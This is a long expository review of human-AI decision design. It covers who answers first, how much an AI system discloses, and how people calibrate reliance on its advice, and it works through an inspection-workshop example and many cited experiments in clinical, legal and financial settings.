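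These results don't mean that people should always answer first, because few designers would install a system that is wrong half the time. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, $g$ the accuracy gained in those cases by answering first, and $l$ the accuracy lost in the others. If all errors cost the same, answering first improves accuracy when

$$e\,g > (1-e)\,l .$$

In Yan's experiment, $g$ was 16.2 percentage points and $l$ was 1.0, so answering first would help on balance if the AI was wrong in more than about 6% of cases. That threshold is very uncertain because the confidence interval for correct advice includes a loss of roughly 12 points, which would raise the threshold to over 40%. People may also follow a system more readily when they know it is rarely wrong, which would increase $g$.

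The formula may help explain why experiments disagree. Answering first protects people from bad advice but can also make them resist good advice, so the result depends partly on how often the AI is right. Fogliato and colleagues used an AI that performed better than the participants and found a slight advantage in showing its advice from the start.

### Diagnosis with a language model

A larger clinical experiment also found no clear advantage for either order. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the physicians named possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each, and chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. The trial randomly assigned 27 of them to see the analysis of a specially prompted version of GPT-4 first, and the other 43 to answer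 using their usual resources before consulting the model.

Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after consulting it. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

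Physicians scored 75% with only their usual resources. This figure comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI afterwards, not a separate control group, and part of the improvement could come from a second look at the case. The AI alone scored 87% on average, with a median of about 90%. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's.

Physicians who saw the AI first took 631 seconds per case, and those who answered first took 688. The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, which raised the answer-first time to 723 seconds. A third of the physicians who answered first wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, compared with 11% of those who saw the AI first.

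Both groups in the trial also had access to a synthesis, a table in which the AI listed the diagnoses, marked who had proposed each one and criticised them all. It appeared automatically for physicians who answered first and was optional for the others, so the trial doesn't compare order alone. Since nobody used the AI without access to a synthesis, the trial also can't show how much the synthesis contributed.

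Some indirect evidence suggests that it helped. An earlier trial with the same cases, by some of the same researchers, found no significant benefit from an ordinary language model. But its participants also had less experience with AI. In that trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

### When the AI sees the person's answer

A synthesis is most useful if both parties have worked independently, and in this trial they often hadn't. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI together with the case. The AI was instructed to make its own analysis, but their answers often influenced it. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group after the trial. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of cases when the AI went second, and in 3% when it went first. For the recommended next steps, the shares were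 52% and 24%.

An AI that has copied the physician's list seems to confirm it but adds almost no evidence that it is right. The physician may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how a clinician's reasoning changes the diagnoses that language models list. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, all since superseded, on 61 published cases, giving each model the case alone and then with a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the model was on average 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it than when it saw the case alone. When the clinician's list left it out, the model was on average 5.4 points less likely to include it.

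Part of the gain is illusory, because a model can include the correct diagnosis just by repeating the clinician's list. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model used in the physician trial, but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The trial's 48% figure may therefore be too high for newer models, though a designer would have to test the particular model to find out.

Models also repeated dangerous suggestions from the clinician's misleading notes. On average, they repeated 32% of the suggested next steps that expert raters placed in the most serious category, potential death. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced this to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored much of the lost accuracy in the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way.

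When the AI is only an adviser, a simpler remedy is to have it analyse the case before it receives the person's answer and have the program store the result until she has answered. Both then work independently, and a second request can produce the synthesis. In Yan's experiment the recommendations were written in advance, so the trainees' answers couldn't influence them. A person's answer can't influence the workshop's sensor system either, because its label depends only on the vibration reading.

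If the AI decides last, however, it has to see the person's answer and should be influenced by it to the right degree. For the sensor system, an engineer can calculate how much weight the answer should get from the inspector's error rates. For a language model, the engineer has to compare the answers it gives alone with its final answers after correct and incorrect human input.

### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

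Showing every answer on every case takes attention, much of it unnecessarily. In the workshop, the label can change the inspector's decision only if her own reading is between −0.71 and 1.06, which happens with 52% of parts. If she could recognise these parts reliably, she could ask for a label only for them and lose no accuracy.

The system could also wait for her answer and alert her only if its label differs, which would happen with 25% of parts. In theory this loses nothing either, because if there is no alert, she knows the label matches her answer. Both designs reduce the number of labels she has to consider, but she can ask at the right time only if she knows when she is unsure, and she benefits from an alert only if she is willing to reconsider an answer she has just given.

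*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested these designs in three online experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately in half of the trials and had to press a key to see it in the other half. They pressed the key only 26.5% of the time. When people asked for advice, they were unsure and tended to follow it. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed some of its correct answers, so overall accuracy was about the same whether or not they had to ask.

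In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. They asked for it in 12.6% of trials, apparently when they doubted the AI. The option didn't improve overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people did worse on the trials where they asked for the score, probably because they held on to their doubts after seeing it.

In the third experiment, 86 people did one block of trials without AI, one with the AI's answer shown at once, and one in which they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Accuracy was 93.2% with advice after disagreements and 92.3% with immediate advice, but the difference wasn't significant. Accuracy was higher in both than without AI.

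The totals are again similar, but the errors differ. When people saw advice only after a disagreement, they rejected correct advice in 4.0% of all trials and accepted bad advice in 0.9%. With immediate advice, the figures were 5.6% and 2.1%. But in another 1.9% of trials, the person had independently made the same error as the AI, so no alert appeared. These shared errors cancelled the advantage in resisting bad advice. The more closely the person's errors correlate with the AI's, the fewer errors this kind of alert can catch.

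How often an alert is right depends on which party is more accurate. When the two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they are equally accurate, half the alerts will be false, whatever the correlation between their errors. In the face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues' figures imply that only a little over a third of the alerts were false, because the AI was more accurate than most participants.

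The balance was much worse in Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*. Fifty licensed pharmacists checked whether the pills in a vial matched a prescription. They did 100 trials with an AI's assessment on screen from the start, 100 in which it appeared only if it disagreed with them, and 100 without AI. The researchers chose difficult images to lower the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79%, so that pharmacists would see enough errors. As a result, the AI was wrong in about four out of five disagreements.

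After each trial with AI, the pharmacists learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. Their ratings moved by an average of 16 points after a disagreement, by 6 when the assessment had been visible from the start, and by 3 when the AI had silently agreed. Most disagreements exposed an AI error, so the larger change after them doesn't show that interrupting people in itself makes their trust less stable. Over all trials, the size of the changes differed only slightly between the two kinds of timing.

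Kim and colleagues also report that trust fell about 2 points more when the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision to accept the pills than when its error was visible from the start. Each design should have produced about 800 trials in which the AI wrongly rejected the right pills, but the comparison uses fewer than 100 for each, so the paper may have mislabelled the types of error. The paper also can't show which timing is better for patients, because it doesn't report accuracy or speed.

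### How the people affected judge the order

Patients, customers and employees may also judge the order by more than accuracy. *Who Leads the Dance?* (Ling, Shao and Cai, 2026) reports three online experiments about investments, product recommendations and promotions at work. Participants considered a decision fairer and were more satisfied with the process when the AI came before the human. The preference was stronger when the outcome was unfavourable or the AI seemed less capable.

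This seems to conflict with what patients want. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Participants rated their trust in the decision at 5.35 out of 7 when the doctor gave an assessment before consulting the AI, 5.17 when the doctor didn't use AI, and 4.87 when the doctor looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis together with the images.

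The two results are compatible if people care about both choices described at the beginning. In the eye clinic, the doctor always made the final decision, and patients wanted the doctor to think independently before making it. In the fairness experiments, the human made the final decision when the AI went first, and participants probably valued that. A design would satisfy both preferences if the AI worked first, the person answered without seeing its result, and the person then made the final decision.

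The timing affected trust only when the AI suggested a diagnosis. When it just highlighted features in the images, trust was about 5.5 in either order. The timing had no significant effect on whether people said they would follow the doctor's advice. The participants were mostly healthy young adults imagining a consultation, with an average age of 25, so real patients may react differently. Their trust is also a poor guide to accuracy, so a clinic that chose the order by trust alone could end up with worse diagnoses, especially if its doctors are reluctant to revise what they have just told a patient.

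### Matching the order to the task

The right order depends on how often each party is wrong, how serious the errors are and how much time there is. The recommendation in the first row below comes from the calculations for the workshop. The other recommendations combine theory with a few experiments, most of which found no significant difference in overall accuracy, so they are starting points for a designer to test in a trial.

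| Error rates | Stakes and time | Arrangement | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is much more accurate, and its designer knows the person's error rates | A machine may make the final decision, and there are many cases | The person answers first and the AI decides | The final answers repeat the person's errors, or are no better than the AI's alone |
| The AI is rarely wrong, and the person is less accurate | Errors are easy to reverse, and there is little time per case | The person sees the AI's answer with the case and decides | When the AI is wrong, people do worse than they would without it |
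| The AI is wrong fairly often, and its errors look convincing | Errors are serious, and there is time for a second look | The person answers, sees the AI's stored answer and decides | People almost never change their answers, even when the AI is right |
| The AI is more accurate, and the two seldom make the same error | Constant advice would be distracting, but an occasional interruption is acceptable | The person answers and sees the AI's answer only if it differs | Most alerts are false, or many errors pass without an alert |
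| The person makes most errors on cases she knows are difficult | There is little time, and most cases are easy | The person asks for advice when she wants it | Many errors occur in cases where she didn't ask |
| Each party notices things that the other misses | Errors are serious, and there are several minutes per case | Both answer independently, the AI prepares a synthesis and the person decides | The AI's first answer changes if it sees the person's, or the pair does no better than the AI alone |

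## Choosing what the first decider passes on

Whoever goes first, the designer has to choose what the second decider will see. The workshop's system could send nothing, give a yes-or-no label, use several warning levels, report a probability, point to selected evidence, or pass on all its information. Someone who used every message perfectly, and searched equally hard for her own evidence whichever message she got, would always want the most informative one. People seldom meet both conditions, so a less informative message sometimes leads to better decisions.

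### Silence

If the system never reports anything, the inspector works alone at an expected cost of 0.253. More often, silence is one of several possible messages, as with a typical alarm, which goes off for a fault and otherwise stays quiet. The inspector loses nothing if she treats silence as a "sound" label and raises her threshold to 1.06. But if she treats silence as no information and keeps her own threshold of −0.35, the expected cost is 0.248 instead of 0.221, and she loses most of the benefit of having the system.

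In this workshop, it would be safer to reverse the alarm so that it signals only the parts the system considers sound. The cost would then be 0.226 even if she ignored the silences, because silence would stand for the less informative label.

A system can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built an early example for pretrial release in the United States. A participant read about a defendant and estimated the risk that he would violate the terms of his release. The system then showed an algorithm's risk score only if a second model predicted that the score was more accurate than the participant's estimate. They trained this second model on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made about defendants whose outcomes were known.

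In a test of the rule, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants. All participants made their own estimate first. Accuracy here is one minus the average squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When participants saw the algorithm's score | Accuracy | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the model predicted it was more accurate | 0.781 | 74% |
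| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The model chose correctly between advice and silence 74% of the time, and the last row shows how much a perfect choice would add. People accepted advice more than twice as often when it came only some of the time, even if the timing was random, so better timing can't be the main reason. Compared with constant advice, the rule reduced people's false-positive rate from 38% to 23% but raised their false-negative rate from 42% to 51%, so a court that worried mostly about missed violations might prefer constant advice.

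Noti and Chen's rule asks whether the algorithm is more accurate than the person, but a person can ignore good advice or misuse it. *Should I stay or should I show?* instead considers the effect on her final decision. For a case with features $x$, the value of showing the information is

$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x),$$

where $r_0$ is the expected loss from people's decisions without the information and $r_1$ the expected loss with it. If the budget allows advice on 20% of cases, the best policy shows it for the 20% with the highest values, leaving out any with a negative value. To estimate the two losses, a designer needs cases that some people have judged with the information and others without it.

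In two user studies, this policy did as well as or better than letting people choose when to see the information. Its advantage varied between tasks, perhaps because people followed information less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

How people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice may depend on how expert they feel. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 online participants eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a choice, read the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group was told that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and saw "No advice available" for two of the decisions. The other group received advice every time. The researchers chose the decisions without advice at random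 and made sure that all the advice was correct, so the advice was equally accurate in both groups.

Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of answers changed to the AI's recommendation after selective advice and 38.2% after constant advice. The difference arose largely because those who received constant advice accepted it less often over time. Among the other participants, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy didn't predict how they reacted to gaps in the advice.

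Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that weighing advice tires people who trust their own judgment. The self-rated experts did report about 20% less mental burden with selective advice, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of withholding advice, because where one group received no advice, the AI urged the other to choose a particular option even if they had already chosen one that was just as good. However, seeing more of these disagreements didn't make the self-rated experts less likely to accept later advice.

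### A yes or a no

An inspector who doesn't know the system's error rates can't calculate the right thresholds for its labels. For this situation, Byun and Wilder's cautious rule is that a person should change her answer only if the advice would justify the change at every level of AI quality she considers possible.

Suppose the inspector knows only that a "sound" label multiplies the odds of a sound part by between 2 and 4. Her best threshold after that label is between 0.35 and 1.04. If she follows the rule, the label changes her decision from scrap to pass only when her reading is below 0.35. She gives up some of the possible benefit, but on average the label can't make her decisions worse.

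A label also hides how far the reading was from the system's threshold.

### Three or four levels

The workshop can recover much of this lost information by splitting the "faulty" label in two. Suppose the system keeps its threshold of −0.35, shows green below it, and adds a boundary at 0.65 between yellow and red. The inspector's thresholds follow from the same formula, with the new shares in place of the old ones.

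| Signal | Sensor reading | Share of sound parts | Share of faulty parts | Chance of a fault | Her threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below −0.35 | 36.4% | 8.9% | 36% | 1.06 |
| Yellow | −0.35 to 0.65 | 37.8% | 27.4% | 63% | −0.03 |
| Red | Above 0.65 | 25.8% | 63.7% | 85% | −1.25 |

For yellow, for example, the odds that the part is sound are 0.429 × 0.378/0.274 = 0.591, and 0.5 + ln 0.591 = −0.03. With these thresholds, the share of sound parts that she scraps is

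$$0.364 \times 0.144 + 0.378 \times 0.511 + 0.258 \times 0.895 = 0.476 ,$$

and the share of faulty parts that she misses is

$$0.089 \times 0.525 + 0.274 \times 0.152 + 0.637 \times 0.012 = 0.096 .$$

The expected cost is therefore 0.3 × 0.476 + 0.7 × 0.096 = 0.210. Moving the boundaries to their best positions changes this figure by less than 0.0001. With four levels, the best boundaries are at about −0.67, 0.13 and 0.95.

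| What the system passes on | Expected cost | Share of the full reading's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.253 | 0% |
| Two levels, stand-alone threshold | 0.221 | 65% |
| Two levels, best threshold for the pair | 0.217 | 73% |
| Three levels | 0.210 | 88% |
| Four levels | 0.208 | 93% |
| The full reading | 0.204 | 100% |

The third level is worth having, but a fourth saves fewer than 3 errors in 1,000 parts.

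Graded warnings can fail because of their names. A part with a yellow signal has a 63% chance of being faulty, compared with 70% for a part that nobody has examined, so yellow is weak evidence that the part is sound, even though it sounds like a mild warning. If the inspector treats yellow like the old "faulty" label and uses a threshold of −0.71, the expected cost is 0.218, and the workshop loses about two thirds of what it gained by splitting the label. Printing "63% faulty" next to the yellow signal might prevent this mistake.

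### A probability

The system could also dispense with levels and report the chance of a fault, $x$, for each part. This tells the inspector as much as the full reading does. With equal costs and $\sigma = 1$, her threshold should be

$$\lambda(x) = \tfrac12 + \ln\frac{1-x}{x} .$$

The base rate doesn't appear in this formula because the system has already used it to calculate $x$. If an inspector lowers her threshold further because 70% of returns are faulty, she counts the base rate twice. Her expected cost is then 0.226, which is higher than if she used a simple label correctly. If the base rate changes, she needs to know which rate the system used before she can correct its figure.

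People have trouble with probabilities even when they don't have to calculate with them. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) cites several studies in which people struggled to judge from a confidence value when to trust a prediction. In one of them, people sometimes made better decisions when the stated probabilities were inaccurate.

A less precise message can help a decision maker who gives an AI's advice too little weight. Suppose an AI estimates a 55% chance that a borrower will repay, and a loan officer who gives that estimate too little weight rejects the application. If the AI reports only that the chance is above 50%, this application gets the same message as many safer ones. The average chance of repayment across those applications is higher than 55%, which may be enough to persuade her to approve the loan.

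Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this idea with 150 loan specialists. Some saw the AI's probability, some saw only whether it was above 30%, 50% or 70%, and others had no AI. Specialists who saw the 50% cut-off were the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over those who saw the probability and 6 points over those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than those who saw the probability.

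In this task, however, the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so they would have done best by always following it. This gives an advantage to a message that is close to an instruction. It also explains why the AI's own cut-off worked well, although the stand-alone threshold isn't the best one for the workshop's pair.

### Predicting the effect of a message

Testing every possible message on people would take too many experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method that needs only one curve, $V(x)$, the probability that a person decides correctly after learning that the AI puts the chance of "yes" at $x$. They call $V$ a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it needs no theory of how people weigh advice or how hard they work.

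The method has three steps:

1. Show people the AI's probabilities for cases with known answers, and plot their accuracy against the probability. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of the cases marked 70% really are "yes".
2. For each message in a proposed design, calculate the share of cases that would receive it, $s_k$, and the average probability among those cases, $x_k$.
3. Read the curve at those averages and add up the results:

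$$\text{predicted accuracy} = \sum_k s_k\,V(x_k) .$$

For an ideal inspector with the green, yellow and red signals, this gives 0.172 × 0.718 + 0.305 × 0.715 + 0.523 × 0.857 = 0.790, which matches the expected cost of 0.210. For a real inspector, the workshop would measure the curve.

How much to disclose depends on the shape of the curve. If it bends upwards everywhere, the full probability is the best message. Where it bends downwards, merging some probabilities into one message improves accuracy. Where a person's accuracy falls below $\max(x, 1-x)$, she would do better to follow the AI, so a designer who can automate should let the AI decide those cases.

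Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve with 1,501 people, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and could search the web. The researchers then tested five designs on new participants.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide with a three-level message | 73.2% | 72.5% |
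| People decide with the full probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with the full probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. As in the workshop, three levels were about as useful as the full probability. In both designs where the AI decided some cases, people did better on the uncertain cases than the AI would have, but showing them the AI's probability for those cases added almost nothing.

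The method assumes that a message's effect depends only on the average probability of the cases it covers. A message covering cases at exactly 70% must have the same effect as one covering an even mix of 50% and 90%. This assumption fails if the person and the AI find the same cases easy, which is probably why people did better without AI than the curve predicted. Amin and colleagues criticise the assumption because overlapping evidence is common. In the experiment, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones, so the method may predict less well where the overlap is greater.

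An August 2026 update of the paper applies the old curve to the probabilities from a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. On its own, the model judged 86.4% of statements correctly. The curve predicts 83.0% accuracy if people see the model's probabilities and make every decision, and 86.7% under the best design, which leaves 13.9% of cases to people. The update needed no new participants, but it assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

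### Selected evidence

The first decider can pass on a few facts about the case instead of a conclusion. The second decider can check these facts and combine them with what she knows, but she also has to consider why she was shown these facts and not others. If the workshop had two vibration sensors and the system always showed the inspector the higher reading, that reading would average 0.56 too high for both sound and faulty parts. If she treated it as an ordinary reading, she would scrap too many parts.

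Guo and Spiess (2026) compare two kinds of reader in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. A naive reader uses only the facts she sees, while a sophisticated reader also knows the rule used to select them and draws conclusions from the selection.

In one of their examples, adapted here to the workshop, a part's seal is either intact (0) or broken (1), and its wear is either 0 or 9 units. All four combinations are equally likely. The inspector has to estimate both values, but the system can show her only one. It shows the seal if the values add up to an odd number and the wear otherwise.

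| Seal | Wear | System shows | Sophisticated reader concludes | Naive reader guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Wear 0 | Seal 0 | Seal 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | Wear 9 | Seal 1 | Seal 0.5 |
| 0 | 9 | Seal 0 | Wear 9 | Wear 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Seal 1 | Wear 0 | Wear 4.5 |

The sophisticated reader never makes an error. The naive reader knows how common each value is but not what the selection means, and her average squared error is 10.25. If the system always showed the wear, her error would be 0.25. The selective rule becomes worse for her as the possible wear increases.

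A designer who doesn't know which kind of reader will use the system should choose the facts for a naive one, because a sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one under any given rule, although she might have done much better with a rule made for her. Rules for naive readers are also easier to find. If the system may show only a few facts, it can try every combination. Finding the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard even if the system shows only one yes-or-no fact, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

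A quicker method for naive readers adds one fact at a time, always the one that brings the reader's estimate closest to what the full data support, and stops when no remaining fact helps. Guo and Spiess simulated this with about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis area. Choosing up to ten facts for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same ten for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. Some facts mislead readers about an unusual home, such as a small house with a feature that normally goes with a large one, and the method can leave these out.

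No people took part in the simulation, and real readers may want facts for other reasons. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, watched 25 physicians think aloud about difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians saw up to eight kinds of information from an AI, including unusual features of the case, what colleagues had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. Each kind affected their reasoning differently, for instance by resolving a contradiction or leading them to consider an alternative. The physicians valued information that added to what they knew and fitted the decision they were working on. The study doesn't show whether the information would improve treatment, but it suggests that a system should choose facts based on what its reader is trying to work out, as well as on how surprising they are.

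### The full case with reasons

A second decider who receives all the evidence and the reasoning behind the advice can check every step. She may also discover where that evidence overlaps with her own, which she couldn't learn from a label or probability alone. For example, if the system's report attributes a high reading to a rattle that the inspector has also heard, she can avoid counting the rattle twice.

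This takes time, and without that check the full case can do more harm than a label, as the earlier calculations for correlated readings showed. Reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Yan's experiment, trainee teachers who saw misleading advice first often copied the reason along with the plan. The full case is therefore most suitable when there are few decisions to make, errors are serious and the second decider has the time and skill to examine the reasoning.

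### When advice replaces the person's own search

The example so far assumes that the inspector examines every part with the same care, whatever the system reports. In practice, people may look less closely when they receive advice. In the experiment with true and false statements, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI reported certainty than when it reported a probability of 50%. Overall, they put in about 10% less effort when they saw the full probability than when they had no AI. The quality of their own evidence barely fell, except on statements that the AI rated very likely to be false.

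Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that advice can make decisions worse in this way even if the person is perfectly rational and the advice is correct. In their model, a person receives advice, updates her beliefs, then decides how much more evidence to gather. Gathering evidence has a cost that depends on how much it reduces her uncertainty. She weighs this cost against the benefit of a better decision, but her employer or patient cares only about the decision.

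Let $G(\mu)$ be the average quality of her final decision if she starts from the belief $\mu$ and then searches as much as she finds worthwhile. Without advice, she starts from $\mu_0$. With advice, she starts from $\mu_y$ with probability $\alpha_y$, depending on the message $y$. The advice changes the quality of her decisions by

$$\sum_y \alpha_y\,G(\mu_y) - G(\mu_0) .$$

If $G$ is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, no advice can make this change negative. If $G$ isn't convex, some advice with only two possible messages will make decisions worse.

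Chen and colleagues give an example with three kinds of patient. Treatment has a value of 1 for low-risk patients (30% of the total), 3 for severe cases (10%) and −3 for patients who shouldn't have it (60%). Without AI, the physician runs tests, and her decisions have an average value of 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the burden of testing on her leaves a net value of 0.120.

Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. The physician treats those patients at once and sends all the others home without tests, because two thirds of them shouldn't have the treatment and finding the rest is no longer worth the effort. Her decisions are now worth only 0.3, all of it from severe cases, so quality falls by about 18%. Some low-risk patients miss the treatment they would have received after testing. The physician is better off, because she gets 0.3 without the effort of testing.

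This can't happen in the workshop if the inspector is rational in the model's sense. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible truths, such as "faulty" and "sound", advice never lowers the average quality of decisions, even if the person searches less. The same is true for any number of categories if all the correct answers are equally valuable and the search cost has a standard form based on Shannon entropy. If the values are unequal, advice still can't lower quality under that cost when there are three categories, but it can when there are four. In a triage example with three serious categories and a routine one, advice shifted some of the person's attention to recognising routine cases, but quality fell by less than 1%.

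Better advice doesn't reliably solve the problem. Whenever harmful advice exists, an AI can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them, because the advice starts to discourage searching before it is good enough to replace the search. Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. In the treatment example, the hospital could prevent the loss by requiring the tests for patients the AI doesn't identify as severe, but it would then have to pay for effort that the physician no longer considers worthwhile.

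## Calibrating trust in the advice

The inspector decides how far to follow whatever the system passes on. To find out whether she follows it too much or too little, the workshop has to record the answer she gives before seeing the label, the label, and her final answer. It then has to dismantle the part to check which of these were correct.

### Counting reliance in 100 cases

Suppose the workshop does this for 100 parts. The inspector and the system are each right on 75 of them at first, and she never changes an answer that matches the label. The numbers are invented, but the overlap between her errors and the system's is close to what the earlier calculations predict.

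| Her first answer | Label | Her final answer | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |

Researchers calculate several rates from a table like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the label | (62 + 3 + 5 + 12) / 100 | 82% |
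| Switch rate: disagreements in which she adopts the label | (3 + 5) / 26 | 31% |
| Over-reliance, counting all wrong labels | (3 + 12) / 25 | 60% |
| Under-reliance, counting all right labels | 8 / 75 | 11% |
| Over-reliance, counting only disagreements | 3 / 13 | 23% |
| Under-reliance, counting only disagreements | 8 / 13 | 62% |

The inspector seems to trust the system too much if we count all the labels, but too little if we count only the disagreements. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies took the first approach and ten the second. The second better measures the system's influence, because the inspector had already made 12 of the 15 errors in the first count before she saw the label.

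Even an inspector with ideal thresholds would reject about 35% of the right labels that contradicted her first answer and accept about 40% of the wrong ones, because nobody can tell for certain which labels are wrong. The inspector in the table accepts fewer wrong labels than that but rejects far too many right ones, so a campaign against over-reliance would probably make her decisions worse.

The rates are also uncertain. With 13 cases, an observed rate of 23% is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 54%, so the workshop would need several hundred parts to learn much about one inspector.

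### Shifting half as far as the advice warrants

The ideal thresholds depend on how reliable the aid is, so an experiment can compare them with people's actual thresholds. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots, the aid was right 93% of the time. An ideal participant's two thresholds would have been separated by about 2.7 standard deviations of the noise. The actual separation was about 1.3 in all three experiments, so participants shifted their thresholds roughly half as far as they should have.

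If the inspector in the workshop shifted her thresholds only half as far, to −0.53 and 0.36, her expected cost would be 0.230. She would still keep about three quarters of the benefit of having the system.

Bartlett and McCarley's participants lost more than this. A person with a $d'$ of 2 who shifted half as far on every trial should reach about 2.9 with that aid, but the participants reached only about 2.6. Their sensitivity was closest to that of someone who adopts the aid's answer on 93% of trials, but they can't have done this, because their measured thresholds would then have been about 4 standard deviations apart.

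*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) offers a likely explanation. In two experiments, participants used noisy numerical readings and an aid's diagnosis to decide whether a signal was present. A random mixture of two strategies best described their behaviour. On some trials they shifted their threshold too little, and on others they ignored their own evidence and deferred to the aid. The two strategies need different remedies, but averaging the threshold across trials hides the difference between them.

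When the answer is a number, the weight of advice takes the place of the threshold shift. If a person's errors have variance $\sigma_H^2$, the advice has variance $\sigma_A^2$ and the errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2} .$$

In the colour-mixing experiment by Love and colleagues, people's first estimates were wrong by about 3 percentage points on average. The accurate recommendations were wrong by 0.75 points and the degraded ones by 5, so the best weights to give them were roughly 0.95 and 0.3. Participants used 0.57 and 0.32, which was far too little for the accurate recommendations and about right for the degraded ones. With the accurate recommendations, their revised estimates were still wrong by 1.6 points, about twice the error of the recommendations themselves.

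Most participants moved a fixed fraction of the way towards the advice, however far it was from their own estimate. This simple averaging best described 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two phases with accurate advice, and 36 in both. Averaging is sensible when all cases are equally difficult, as they were here, so the participants' mistake was the fraction they chose. Averaging works badly when the person has special information about some cases, as in the demand forecasts discussed earlier.

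### What people report and what they do

How much the inspector says she trusts the system might be a poor guide to how she uses its labels, although asking her would be easier than recording three answers for every part. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at only 0.25 with how often they agreed with the AI, so reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variance in agreement. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust but followed the AI just as often.

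In the same experiment, participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were more likely to accept its errors than those who saw it immediately. Yan found the opposite with trainee teachers.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found a much closer link between trust and behaviour. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with help from a simulated AI. Each person worked through 30 problems. After each one, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The correlation between this rating and the switch rate on the next problem was between 0.80 and 0.95.

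These correlations are higher partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating and compared the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. They also measured trust just before each decision, whereas Spillner and colleagues measured it once at the end.

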